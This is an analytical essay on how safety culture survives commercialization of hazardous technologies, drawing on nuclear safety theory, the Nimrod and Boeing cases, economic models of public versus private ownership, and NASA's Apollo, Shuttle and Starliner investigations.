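# How safety culture carries over when a technology moves from state programs to commercial firms

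## What safety culture is, and what changes when a technology is commercialized

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions that determine how much weight an organization gives safety when it conflicts with cost or schedule. People use the term mostly for dangerous technologies such as nuclear reactors, aircraft and spacecraft. Governments built or paid for early versions of several of these, and private firms later took them over. Commercialization moves design authority, ownership or the acceptance of risk from a state program to a company. Computing was also commercialized. Only some safety practices carry over. Which ones do is now important for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because private companies build them and some people want the state to take a larger part.

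### The meaning of the term

The term "safety culture" comes from a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its meaning remained open until the group tried to settle it five years later in *Safety Culture* (1991), often cited as INSAG-4. That report defines safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. Later IAEA wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, extends the definition from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general.

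State programs are not always careful. Chernobyl was a state plant in a state industry. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) quotes a Soviet nuclear engineer's account of how that industry hid its accidents for 35 years, even from people who ran the plants, so that nobody could learn from them.

The IAEA's advisers recognized that their definition relied on attitudes, which can't be seen, and that any manager who read a list of good attitudes would reply, "But this is what we do already". So they proposed judging attitudes by visible signs, such as whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, and how managers talk about a restart that safety checks have delayed. They also warned that good practices are not enough "if applied mechanically".

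This was still too vague for Reason. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, called the IAEA definition a "motherhood" statement, an ideal with no means of reaching it, and broke the idea into parts that a manager could build:

- a reporting culture, in which people report their own errors and near-misses;
- a just culture, in which they know where the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior lies, and trust that an honest report will not bring punishment;
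- a flexible culture, in which control passes to the people who know the task best when things go wrong, and back to the hierarchy afterward;
- a learning culture, in which the organization draws the right conclusions from its reports and acts on them.

An organization with all of these knows the state of its hazards. Reason called this an informed culture and equated it with a safety culture.

Edgar Schein, an organizational theorist at MIT, argued in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014) that the core of a group's culture is the assumptions it has learned from solving past problems and no longer notices. The next layer is espoused values, which the organization proclaims, and the outermost is artifacts, the behavior and objects a visitor can see. These layers often conflict. Utility workers in New York, for example, left off their required safety glasses in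 hot manholes because the lenses steamed up and they could not see the work. Schein also doubted that an organization has a single safety culture. Executives watch the finances, engineers try to design out human error, operators deal with surprises, and each group has its own idea of what is safe enough.

Reason and Schein differ on how new practices become culture, which matters a good deal for commercialization. Reason sided with managers who think of culture as something an organization *has*, and he thought that changing practices tends to change beliefs. If he is right, a regulator who forces a routine on a reluctant firm may eventually change its culture too. Schein agreed that new behavior can become culture, but in his account the behavior comes from designers, operators and executives working out together which risks worry them most. A firm that receives the finished routine in a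 manual has skipped that discussion.

### Culture, practice and outcome

Discussions of safety culture conflate culture, practices and outcomes. Culture is the habit of attention. A safety practice is a specific routine that anyone can observe, such as a hazard analysis, an incident report or an independent review. An outcome is an accident or the absence of one.

Reason himself inferred safety culture from accident outcomes. He noted that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident differed by a factor of 42 between the world's best and worst airlines, from 1 in 11 million to 1 in 260,000, though they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributed the "lion's share" of the gap to safety culture. He may be right, but he offered no measure of culture for those airlines, and he conceded that national and company resources also play a part.

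Within a single organization the inference is weaker still, because accidents are rare and a clean record can mean very little. In September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The design flaw went back decades. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review*, found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

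The Nimrod is also the best-documented case of a safety practice followed in form only. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that the Ministry of Defence outsourced all the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers, and that hardly anyone at the base that flew and maintained the Nimrods knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The safety case, which Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", left 40 percent of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the one that destroyed XV230.

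Safety paperwork outlasts safety habits because outsiders can see it. A customer or auditor can check that a hazard analysis exists, but can hardly check whether the engineer who wrote it was worried. Haddon-Cave complained that audits looked at process and rarely at substance. Attention takes experienced people's time, and a manager who cuts it will usually see no effect for years. The paperwork may also serve other purposes. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that much of what organizations do in the name of safety is a performance with purposes besides preventing injury. Haddon-Cave gives the example of consultants who padded safety cases to justify their invoices. Reason gives an older example from the Victorian navy, where captains won promotion for gleaming ships and crews polished the watertight doors until they leaked.

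Boeing, the American aircraft maker, shows the same gap in a private firm. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress required a panel of experts to examine the company. *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024), issued through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, draws on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of company documents. Boeing's safety management system, a formal company-wide process for finding hazards, reducing risk, checking the results and reporting concerns, matched international and FAA frameworks on paper, but employees had trouble explaining their own part in it. The company counted how many people finished the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. Schein would have started by asking about the mismatch between Boeing's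 stated priorities and its incentives. In 2022 its policy called safety "our top priority", while product safety determined about 4 percent of that year's annual incentive award, though the board also considered safety when it judged individual executives.

### Five arrangements between state and market

Programs fall on a range from "state" to "commercial." A program's place on that range depends on who writes the safety requirements, who sees the technical data, who pays for delay, and who accepts the risk by deciding that the system is safe enough to use.

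| Arrangement | Writes requirements | Sees the data | Pays for delay | Accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The agency | The agency | Taxpayers | The agency |
| Cost-plus contractor | The agency, in detail | Contractor and agency | Mostly taxpayers | The agency |
| Fixed-price service | The agency sets the main requirements; the firm sets the rest | The firm; the agency within its contract rights | Mostly the firm | The agency, for its own people and cargo |
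| Regulated private market | The regulator sets a minimum; the firm sets the rest | The firm; the regulator in part | The firm and its customers | The firm, once the regulator has approved the product |
| Private market without a safety regulator | The firm | The firm | The firm and its customers | The firm decides; users and bystanders bear the harm |

In a government laboratory, an engineer who doubts a test result can walk down the corridor and ask for the data. Everyone still faces deadlines and budget limits, but the people who want to keep to the schedule work for the same agency as those responsible for managing the hazard.

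A cost-plus contract repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. NASA bought the Space Shuttle largely this way. Under such a contract, the contractor loses little by stopping to investigate an anomaly and gains little by finishing early. Because the agency pays for the hours worked, it also has a strong claim to see the results.

Under a fixed-price contract, the firm is paid an agreed sum and covers any cost overruns. NASA now buys astronaut flights to the International Space Station on these terms. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (2026), the agency awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion in 2014, and the two companies own their vehicles. New Space Economy reports that Boeing's Starliner capsule ran years late and that the company has lost more than $2 billion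 on it. NASA paid an extra $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights, so its price was not entirely fixed.

This arrangement is odd because the agency still bears the risk but sees much less of the work. NASA had limited contractual rights to Boeing's flight simulator data, and the Inspector General found that it did not use them. Yet the government still decided whether to put astronauts aboard. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it," Administrator Jared Isaacman said in a statement reprinted in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026).

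Airliners belong to the regulated private market. The FAA sets minimum rules and certifies that a design meets them, but no agency orders the aircraft. Much of the checking is done through delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a firm's own employees approve compliance on the regulator's behalf. More than 1,000 people do this work at Boeing, so part of the FAA's information comes from people whose salaries depend on the company. The expert panel found that a reorganization had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees but had not eliminated them, particularly in pay and furlough rankings.

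Most commercial software has no safety regulator. The vendor decides what to test and when to ship, and the license terms typically leave the buyer with much of the loss if the product fails. Courts and concern for reputation still put some pressure on vendors, though usually after the harm is done.

A program can also be state-run in some functions and commercial in others. The state owned and flew the Nimrod and accepted its risks, while private companies wrote the argument that it was safe.

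### How a practice moves between organizations

A practice needs some means of getting from a state program to a firm, or back again. There are six main routes:

- Staff: NASA is turning contractor jobs back into civil service posts, which Isaacman described as regaining "lost muscle memory" in engineering, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*.
- Written standards: Boeing modeled its safety management system on frameworks from the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for civil flying.
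- Contracts: the safety culture handbook that NASA (2015) issued applies to outside contractors only as far as their contracts specify.
- Law: in 2020 Congress told the FAA to begin requiring safety management systems from aircraft manufacturers.
- Tools: consultants drew up safety arguments for British military equipment in a diagram format called goal-structured notation, and Haddon-Cave later cautioned a civil nuclear audience about the same format.
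- Shared institutions: NASA runs a confidential reporting system for civil pilots, which received more than 30,000 reports in 1995.

Staff are probably the main carriers of safety culture, because they bring their assumptions with them as well as their routines. Fisher and Chung (2025) note in *The eyes and ears of the railway* that researchers have long seen frontline workers as crucial carriers of safety norms. A firm can also lose safety culture when staff leave, even if its manuals remain. Experienced engineers left Boeing or retired during the pandemic, and the expert panel worried that those who remained had less time to train their successors.

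In the pilots' reporting system, NASA collects the reports and has no power to punish the pilots who file them. The FAA can punish them, but under the rules Reason describes, it waived the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot had reported it within ten days. The waiver excluded crimes, accidents and recent offenders. A private airline could easily set up a similar system for collecting reports, but it could not by itself promise that the regulator would waive penalties.

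### Why a practice might survive, and how to tell

A practice may survive commercialization because staff believe in it, because a customer pays for it, or because an outsider can require it. If staff belief sustains the practice, we would expect it to continue when nobody is checking and to fade as the believers leave. If a customer's money sustains it, it should not extend to the firm's products outside that customer's contract. If an outsider's power sustains it, we would expect the firm to follow the rule closely and skip the practice wherever the rule has gaps.

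Real cases mix outside power and belief. Boeing had to adopt a safety management system under a 2015 settlement with the FAA, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2024). Its board expanded the system after the 737 MAX crashes, and the 2020 law followed. Outside power clearly got the system started. It is much less certain that belief has since taken hold, because many employees told the expert panel they doubted the system would last.

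No single kind of evidence can separate the three explanations. Accident investigators get unusual access to documents and witnesses, as they did after the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but they study failures, so they don't examine organizations with the same bad habits that were lucky enough to avoid an accident. Contracts, regulations and archives establish what a firm had to do and what it filed, but a firm that is safe only on paper can have the same records. Statistics on changes of ownership cover many firms, but they mostly measure outcomes rather than the habits that produced them.

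Surveys come closest to measuring what people believe, but they also have limitations. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) says they show only the surface at one moment and are useful mainly for starting conversations. Response rates can also be low. When the FAA's aviation safety office surveyed its staff, 30 percent replied in 2022 and 37 percent in 2023, compared with 70 percent or more in similar surveys at the US nuclear regulator. Whether survey scores predict accidents is a separate question.

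A technology's age complicates comparisons of its safety under state and commercial operators. States often run a technology while it is young and engineers are still discovering how it fails, and firms tend to inherit it later. If accidents then become rarer, the new owners may deserve the credit, or the technology may have matured. Age can also raise the risk of accidents, as it did with the Nimrod, whose maintenance problems grew as the ministry kept postponing its retirement. The fairest comparisons are between state and private operators of the same technology in the same years, but these are hard to find because governments rarely hand over half of a program and keep the rest.

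## What economic and organizational theory predicts

Economists and organizational researchers disagree about how much it matters who owns a dangerous technology. Economists look at who gains when a manager saves money and who bears the harm. Organizational researchers pay more attention to how the technology works and what the people running it have learned to overlook, and these may not change when a company takes over from the state.

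### The Hart-Shleifer-Vishny model

The best-known economic model of this choice is in *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which uses prisons to examine when a government should run a service with its own employees and when it should pay a private contractor. Ownership matters because nobody can foresee everything a contract should cover, and the owner decides whatever it leaves open. *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) explains that if a government could write everything it wanted into the contract, it could get the same service from anyone, and ownership would not matter.

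In the model, one manager runs the prison and can put effort into two kinds of change:

- Effort e cuts costs. It saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), as when the manager hires cheaper guards.
- Effort i improves quality. It is worth β(i) to society, after subtracting any extra running costs.

The prison's benefit to society is B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i), and its running cost is C = C₀ − c(e), where B₀ and C₀ are their values without any changes. The manager also bears the cost of the effort, e + i. The government and the manager can both see what the changes do, but neither could prove it to a court, so no contract can reward or forbid the changes.

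The table gives the conditions that determine how much effort the manager makes. Here c′(e) is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′ and β′ are defined the same way.

| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

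Society does best if the manager keeps working to cut costs until the saving from one more unit of effort, minus the harm it causes, equals the unit's cost of 1. Effort to improve quality should likewise continue until the benefit of the last unit equals its cost.

A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keeps all the savings. The government bears the resulting harm, so the contractor ignores it when deciding how much to cut, and cuts too much. The contractor also makes too few improvements, because it earns nothing from them unless the government agrees to pay extra, and even then it gets only half the gain.

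A public employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government cares about quality, so it takes the harm into account. But the employee gets little for a good idea, because the government could replace her and still keep a share 1 − λ of the gain. The two sides therefore bargain only over the remaining λ, and she gets half of it, or λ/2. As a result, she puts too little effort into both kinds of change.

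Hart and colleagues conclude that costs are always lower under a private contractor, while quality may be higher or lower.

### A worked example

Suppose that c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The public employee then keeps a quarter of any gain, while the contractor keeps half the gain from an improvement and all of the saving from a cost cut. Suppose also that the harm b is a fixed share of the saving c. Each extra unit of cost-cutting then does a little less harm than the last, whereas Hart and colleagues assume it does at least as much. The conditions in the table still hold, because the net saving, c − b, grows more slowly as effort rises.

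The contractor sets c′(e) = 2/√e = 1, which gives e = 4 and a saving of 8, no matter how much harm the cuts do.

| Harm as share of saving | Provider | Saving | Harm | Quality gain | Cost of effort | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Private | 8.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.0 |
| 75% | Public | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 1.9 |
| 25% | Private | 8.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| 25% | Public | 1.50 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.39 | 2.7 |

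When the harm is 75 percent of the saving, public provision is better, mostly because the employee does so little. When it is 25 percent, the contractor is much better and also delivers higher quality, because its improvements outweigh the harm. The two are equal when the harm is about 63 percent of the saving. The ranking therefore depends on this percentage, which by assumption no outsider can verify.

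The most important case for safety may be one that Hart and colleagues rule out, where cutting costs does more harm than it saves. For example, skipping an inspection might save $1 million but add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, which is $10 million of expected harm. If the harm in the earlier example were 150 percent of the saving, the contractor would still save 8, and society would end up 5 worse off. The public employee would make no cuts, and the net benefit would be 1.75.

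### How far the model applies to safety

Hart and colleagues thought that private firms should make weapons, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters so much. That seems right for range or accuracy, which a buyer can test before paying, but less convincing for safety, because no acceptance test can rule out a one-in-a-thousand failure. They wanted the armed forces to stay public, partly because a government can dismiss a general on suspicion but has to wait for a private army to break its contract. Similarly, a government can act on a worrying safety problem in its own program, but has to wait for a contractor to breach its contract.

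In their model, the contractor also works for a fixed price, so it keeps whatever it saves, unlike a cost-plus contractor. Dalen and Moen, in *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible*, add cost-sharing to the model and find that it weakens the incentive to cut quality but encourages managers to spend money on perks. They still prefer public ownership when quality-cutting is a serious problem. Private companies built NASA's vehicles both before and after the agency switched to fixed prices, so by this reasoning the payment terms may have mattered more for safety than any change of owner.

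The public employee is safer in the model only because the government sees the harm and cares about it, neither of which is guaranteed in a state program. Engineers may know of a danger that their agency's leaders don't, and leaders with a launch date to meet may prefer not to ask. *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* (Schmitz 2023) criticizes this literature for assuming that both sides have the same information, and finds that when they don't, ownership matters even if the government can write incentive contracts. Researchers also disagree about why public managers have weak incentives. Hart and colleagues attribute this to how easily the government can replace them, while *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes it to managers' lack of control and to looser budgets. If loose budgets are the reason, an agency with a tight budget may lose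 some of its safety advantage even if it remains entirely public.

The prison evidence in the 1997 paper is thin, but it shows how a contract can miss what matters. Most of the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons required a prison to have written rules on a subject without saying what the rules should be. Such standards can easily lead to the kind of paper safety that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod's safety case. In New Jersey, the company ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention center partly by assuming lower wages for its staff. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, yet ESMOR was able to employ people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It also broke the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce them. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and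 called the police from a pay phone.

A comparison of three Tennessee prisons is harder to interpret. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff in 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at the two state prisons. State evaluators nonetheless rated all three very highly and warned that the prisons might report injuries differently. A prison with a good reporting culture, in Reason's sense, would also record more injuries.

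### Reputation, liability and insurance

The basic model leaves out some of the reasons firms have to be careful. In *State versus Private Ownership*, Shleifer argues that a firm that wants repeat business will avoid quality cuts its customers would resent, and that customers who can go elsewhere will leave if it makes them. He concludes that government ownership is likely to be better only when four conditions all hold: firms could save a lot by cutting quality in ways no contract can cover, innovation is relatively unimportant, competition is weak, and concern for reputation is weak. Even then, he would consider a nonprofit, because its managers have less to gain from cutting quality.

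Reputation encourages a firm to be careful only if customers can find out what it did, and when accidents are rare they mostly can't. If a careful firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 1-in-100 chance, their chances of getting through ten years without a disaster are 99 percent and 90 percent. A buyer who compares their records will usually see no difference. Repeat business also does little to restrain a firm that is close to bankruptcy or has no rivals, or to protect people who live under a flight path but aren't customers.

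Courts can make a firm pay people who never bought anything from it, but only up to what it owns. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this limit can lead a firm to take too little care. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and L the loss if one happens. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. But a firm with assets y smaller than L can lose only y, so a risk-neutral firm minimizes x + p(x)y. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could do $1 billion of damage. A precaution that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of that accident is worth $1 million to society, but the utility would pay no more than $200,000 for it.

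The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. But a court then has to decide what proper care is, which is difficult when few people outside the firm understand the technology.

Insurance can fix this if the law makes firms buy full cover and the insurer can observe how much care they take. In Shavell's model, firms then take the right amount of care, because the insurer charges careless firms more. Without a legal requirement, firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses that they would never have to pay. If the insurer can't observe care, a fully insured firm takes none. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but may struggle to tell how well it trains its operators. Insurance should therefore preserve safety practices better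 than safety culture.

In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental records improved substantially and that their production fell. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), large drillers barely changed, and the small firms with the worst records left the market, so some of the improvement came from their exit rather than from reform. Insurers based premiums partly on each driller's history, which was possible because drilling violations are common enough to leave one.

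Selling an asset can also be a way to escape liability. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examines what happens when companies sell oil and gas wells, which the owner must eventually seal to prevent leaks. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, and that wells run by small firms were especially unlikely to be sealed. These wells had already stopped producing, so the difference is unlikely to come from more efficient owners keeping old wells in production longer. The sellers and buyers were all private, so the study cannot compare firms with the state, but it suggests looking at how much the new owner stands to lose.

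The state can usually pay for a disaster that would bankrupt a company. That helps the victims, though the officials who accepted the risk don't pay for it themselves. Shavell also considers direct regulation, which works only as well as the regulator understands the hazard.

### Organizational theories

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The technologies are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Managers also face conflicting demands, because complexity requires operators to use their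 own judgment, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly.

If Perrow is right, a new owner who keeps the same design and runs it at the same pace should have about as many serious accidents as the old one. Perrow did think power matters. Influential people fly, and a crash drives away passengers, so airlines have strong reasons to be safe. In shipping, the victims are mostly sailors with little influence, or strangers affected by a spill. This suggests asking who would be hurt in an accident after a technology is commercialized, as well as who would own it.

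Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. In the 1980s they began studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which seemed to run hazardous technologies with remarkably few accidents. These included Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All of them trained constantly and had people check one another's work. In an emergency, junior staff with the right knowledge could make decisions that normally belonged to their superiors. Diablo Canyon belonged to a private utility, so state ownership can't be essential. On this theory, safety should survive a change of owner if the experienced staff stay and the new owner keeps paying for spare capacity that looks wasteful when nothing goes wrong.

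The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, so some may have been lucky. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls, some of which the military had failed to learn from, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. The close calls happened even though the weapons program was state-owned, generously funded and strictly disciplined throughout.

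The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the Challenger disaster. An organization gradually accepts a known departure from its requirements because nothing has yet gone wrong. Engineers notice a problem that the design does not allow for, study it, decide that the risk is acceptable and record the decision. The next flight goes well. When the problem comes back slightly worse, they compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the original requirement.

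The contractor in Hart and colleagues' model knowingly makes cuts that do harm, whereas Vaughan's engineers believe they are following the rules. In Vaughan's account, schedules and budgets matter because they shape what seems normal. State agencies have both, so changing the owner would not stop this process. The change might interrupt it if newcomers question old decisions, or make it worse if they inherit a document describing the risk as acceptable and never meet the people who had doubts. A contract also adds another boundary between the people who see a problem and those who decide what to do about it.

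### Rival predictions

An accident at a private firm would fit nearly all of these theories, so it would do little to distinguish them. Comparing different parts of a firm's work would be more useful. If incentives sustain a safety practice, the firm should follow it only where the customer's contract or the regulator's rules require it. High-reliability theory predicts instead that the same engineers will be about as careful on a private customer's project as on the government's.

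Perrow would expect little difference in safety between state and private owners of the same technology. Hart and colleagues would expect a difference, but its direction would depend on how much harm each cost saving does. Studies of nuclear plants, railways and airlines come closest to testing these predictions. Shavell's argument implies that the owner's wealth should also matter, with the worst results at firms that could not pay for the accidents they might cause.

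The theories also differ on timing. Incentives change as soon as the new owner takes over, so practices that depend on them should begin to change soon afterward. If safety depends on experienced staff, it should decline more slowly, as they leave. Normalization of deviance should grow with each success under either kind of owner, and may already be well advanced by the transfer.

Investigators' records of what managers knew can help show whether they took a risk deliberately or came to accept it gradually. The economic explanation fits better if a manager understood a danger and accepted it to save money, or avoided an analysis that might have revealed it, while Vaughan's fits better if reviewers accepted a slightly larger problem each time over a long series of reviews.

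## Accident investigations at NASA before and after commercial crew

NASA sent astronauts into space in its own vehicles until the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, and later on fixed-price flights bought through its Commercial Crew Program. Investigators have questioned NASA staff at length about what went wrong under each arrangement. The comparison is awkward because NASA's three fatal spacecraft accidents all happened under the old arrangement, while the worst event under the new one injured nobody.

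### Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia

On January 27, 1967, a fire broke out in an Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad and killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which most materials burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inward, so pressure from the fire held it shut. NASA's review board could not determine for certain what ignited the fire. It found poor wiring and quality control at the builder, North American Aviation, and management problems between NASA's centers and the company. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket carried no fuel. NASA had already flown 16 crews in pure oxygen without a fire, and it seems to have treated those flights as evidence that the practice was safe.

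After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, engineers redesigned the hatch, removed much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the pad. But most members of the review board worked for NASA, and critics in Congress complained that the agency had investigated itself. In 1968 Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and Congress but cannot stop a launch. According to the Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its members visit sites and question managers but do not normally carry out detailed technical analysis.

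The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, where rubber O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch, which went ahead at 36°F.

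The Rogers Commission, appointed by the president, found that the senior NASA officials who decided to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol's engineers had advised against it. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the evening before the launch. NASA had cut its safety staff and placed some safety offices under the managers whose work they were supposed to check, while trying to increase to 24 flights a year. Thiokol had a cost-plus contract, but the commission concluded that its managers had still given way "in order to accommodate a major customer".

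In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan, who drew "normalization of deviance" from the same records, took a different view of the managers. Engineers first saw a damaged O-ring after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981. In 1985 Marshall formally listed the problem as a launch constraint, then waived the constraint before every later flight. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the managers asked for data, as they always did, and the engineers had very little on how cold affected the O-rings.

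After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA created a headquarters safety office that reported directly to the administrator, and redesigned the failed booster joint under outside review. It lost another crew in a similar way on February 1, 2003, when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth with seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had struck and holed the shuttle's left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that tanks had shed foam on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights for which it had pictures, although the requirements allowed no such debris. Engineers tried three times during Columbia's flight to get photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Those managers also had a deadline of February 19, 2004, for finishing the core of the space station, and headquarters had sent out a screensaver that counted down to it.

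The Columbia board considered NASA's culture as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It also criticized an earlier step toward commercialization, the partial outsourcing of the Shuttle program that commercial crew later replaced. In 1996 NASA had handed most Shuttle operations to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of two aerospace companies, and had reduced its own staff and inspections. Advisers had assured the agency that the Shuttle was a mature system.

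The board's main organizational remedy was to give technical authority, the power to block a decision on safety grounds, to engineers who do not report to the manager responsible for schedule and cost. The board wanted these engineers to be responsible for the technical requirements, approve every waiver and have a separate budget. NASA set up a version of this system in 2005, after a 2004 survey of its culture, and later spread it among its field centers. All the members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had resigned in September 2003 amid criticism that the panel had too little influence, and NASA appointed a new panel.

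### What the commercial crew contracts changed

NASA began paying for commercial crew designs in 2010, under agreements that let it reward progress but not impose safety requirements. A small contract in 2012 covered the companies' certification plans, and the main fixed-price contracts came in 2014. By then both companies had settled much of their designs.

NASA had specified the Shuttle's design in detail, but for commercial crew it mostly specified what the vehicle had to do: carry astronauts to the station, stay docked for about 210 days, survive certain failures and keep the estimated risk of losing the crew below 1 in 270. The companies chose how to meet these requirements and could propose their own engineering standards in place of NASA's if the agency agreed they were equivalent.

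NASA's engineers also saw less of the contractors' work under commercial crew. The agency uses "oversight" to mean directing a contractor's work and "insight" to mean being able to look at it. Commercial crew relied on insight, with a smaller staff. In February 2026, reporters asked NASA officials about the agency's Moon rocket, which Boeing also helps to build. The officials replied that NASA owns much of that rocket's design and supervises the subcontractors more directly, whereas it had bought Starliner more like a service (SpaceQ, 2026).

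The formal certification process changed less. The company produced the test results, analyses and hazard reports, and NASA reviewed them, approved any variances from its requirements and decided whether astronauts could fly. NASA also kept its technical authority, so its engineers could still object. But they could object only to what they could see and understand, and each extra test they asked for cost the company money unless NASA changed the contract.

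### Starliner's flights

Starliner had propulsion problems long before it carried a crew. On the first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, the capsule's clock was wrong, so its software fired the thrusters far too often and ten of them failed. In August 2021, before the second flight, 13 of 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut, and Boeing had to replace the service module, the section behind the cabin that holds much of the propulsion system. Three more thrusters failed when the capsule flew in May 2022. Investigators misdiagnosed some of these faults, and NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes Isaacman's complaint that the investigations of these flights often stopped at the direct cause or accepted a fault as "an unexplained anomaly".

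Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on Starliner's first crewed test on June 5, 2024. As they approached the station, five service module thrusters shut down. The capsule could no longer move forward, and its crew had only partial control over where it pointed. They flew it by hand within 250 meters of the station while controllers test-fired the thrusters and recovered four of the five, which was enough to dock. Investigators later praised the decision to stay near the station, because backing away for another attempt could have made the thruster problems worse.

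Starliner's thrusters had not broken, but the software stopped using them when the pressure in the combustion chamber went outside programmed limits. Emily B (2026) explains in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that heat had turned some of the oxidizer to vapor before it reached the chamber, and bulging valve seals had restricted the flow. Helium, which pressurizes the propellant, also leaked from seven of the service module's eight manifolds.

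NASA and Boeing spent about two months trying to work out whether the crew could safely go home in the capsule. NASA sent it back empty in September 2024. On the way down a different thruster failed, this time in the crew module, leaving only one working thruster for that axis of control. If that one had also failed with astronauts aboard, they would have died. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected to be away for as little as eight days, returned on a SpaceX Dragon the following March.

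### The investigation

In February 2025 NASA chartered an independent team, which interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. A year later the agency released the team's 312-page report. The Space Review's *We failed them* notes that NASA blacked out much of the technical material, but less of the part on organization. The team identified three root causes, none of them a component failure:

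- NASA's hands-off approach in the program's early years left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to certify it with confidence.
- Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making sure that all the parts function together, was inadequate. Its thrusters operated outside the range for which it had qualified them, and it did not supervise its subcontractors closely enough.
- The Commercial Crew Program was so intent on having two successful providers that it accepted more risk.

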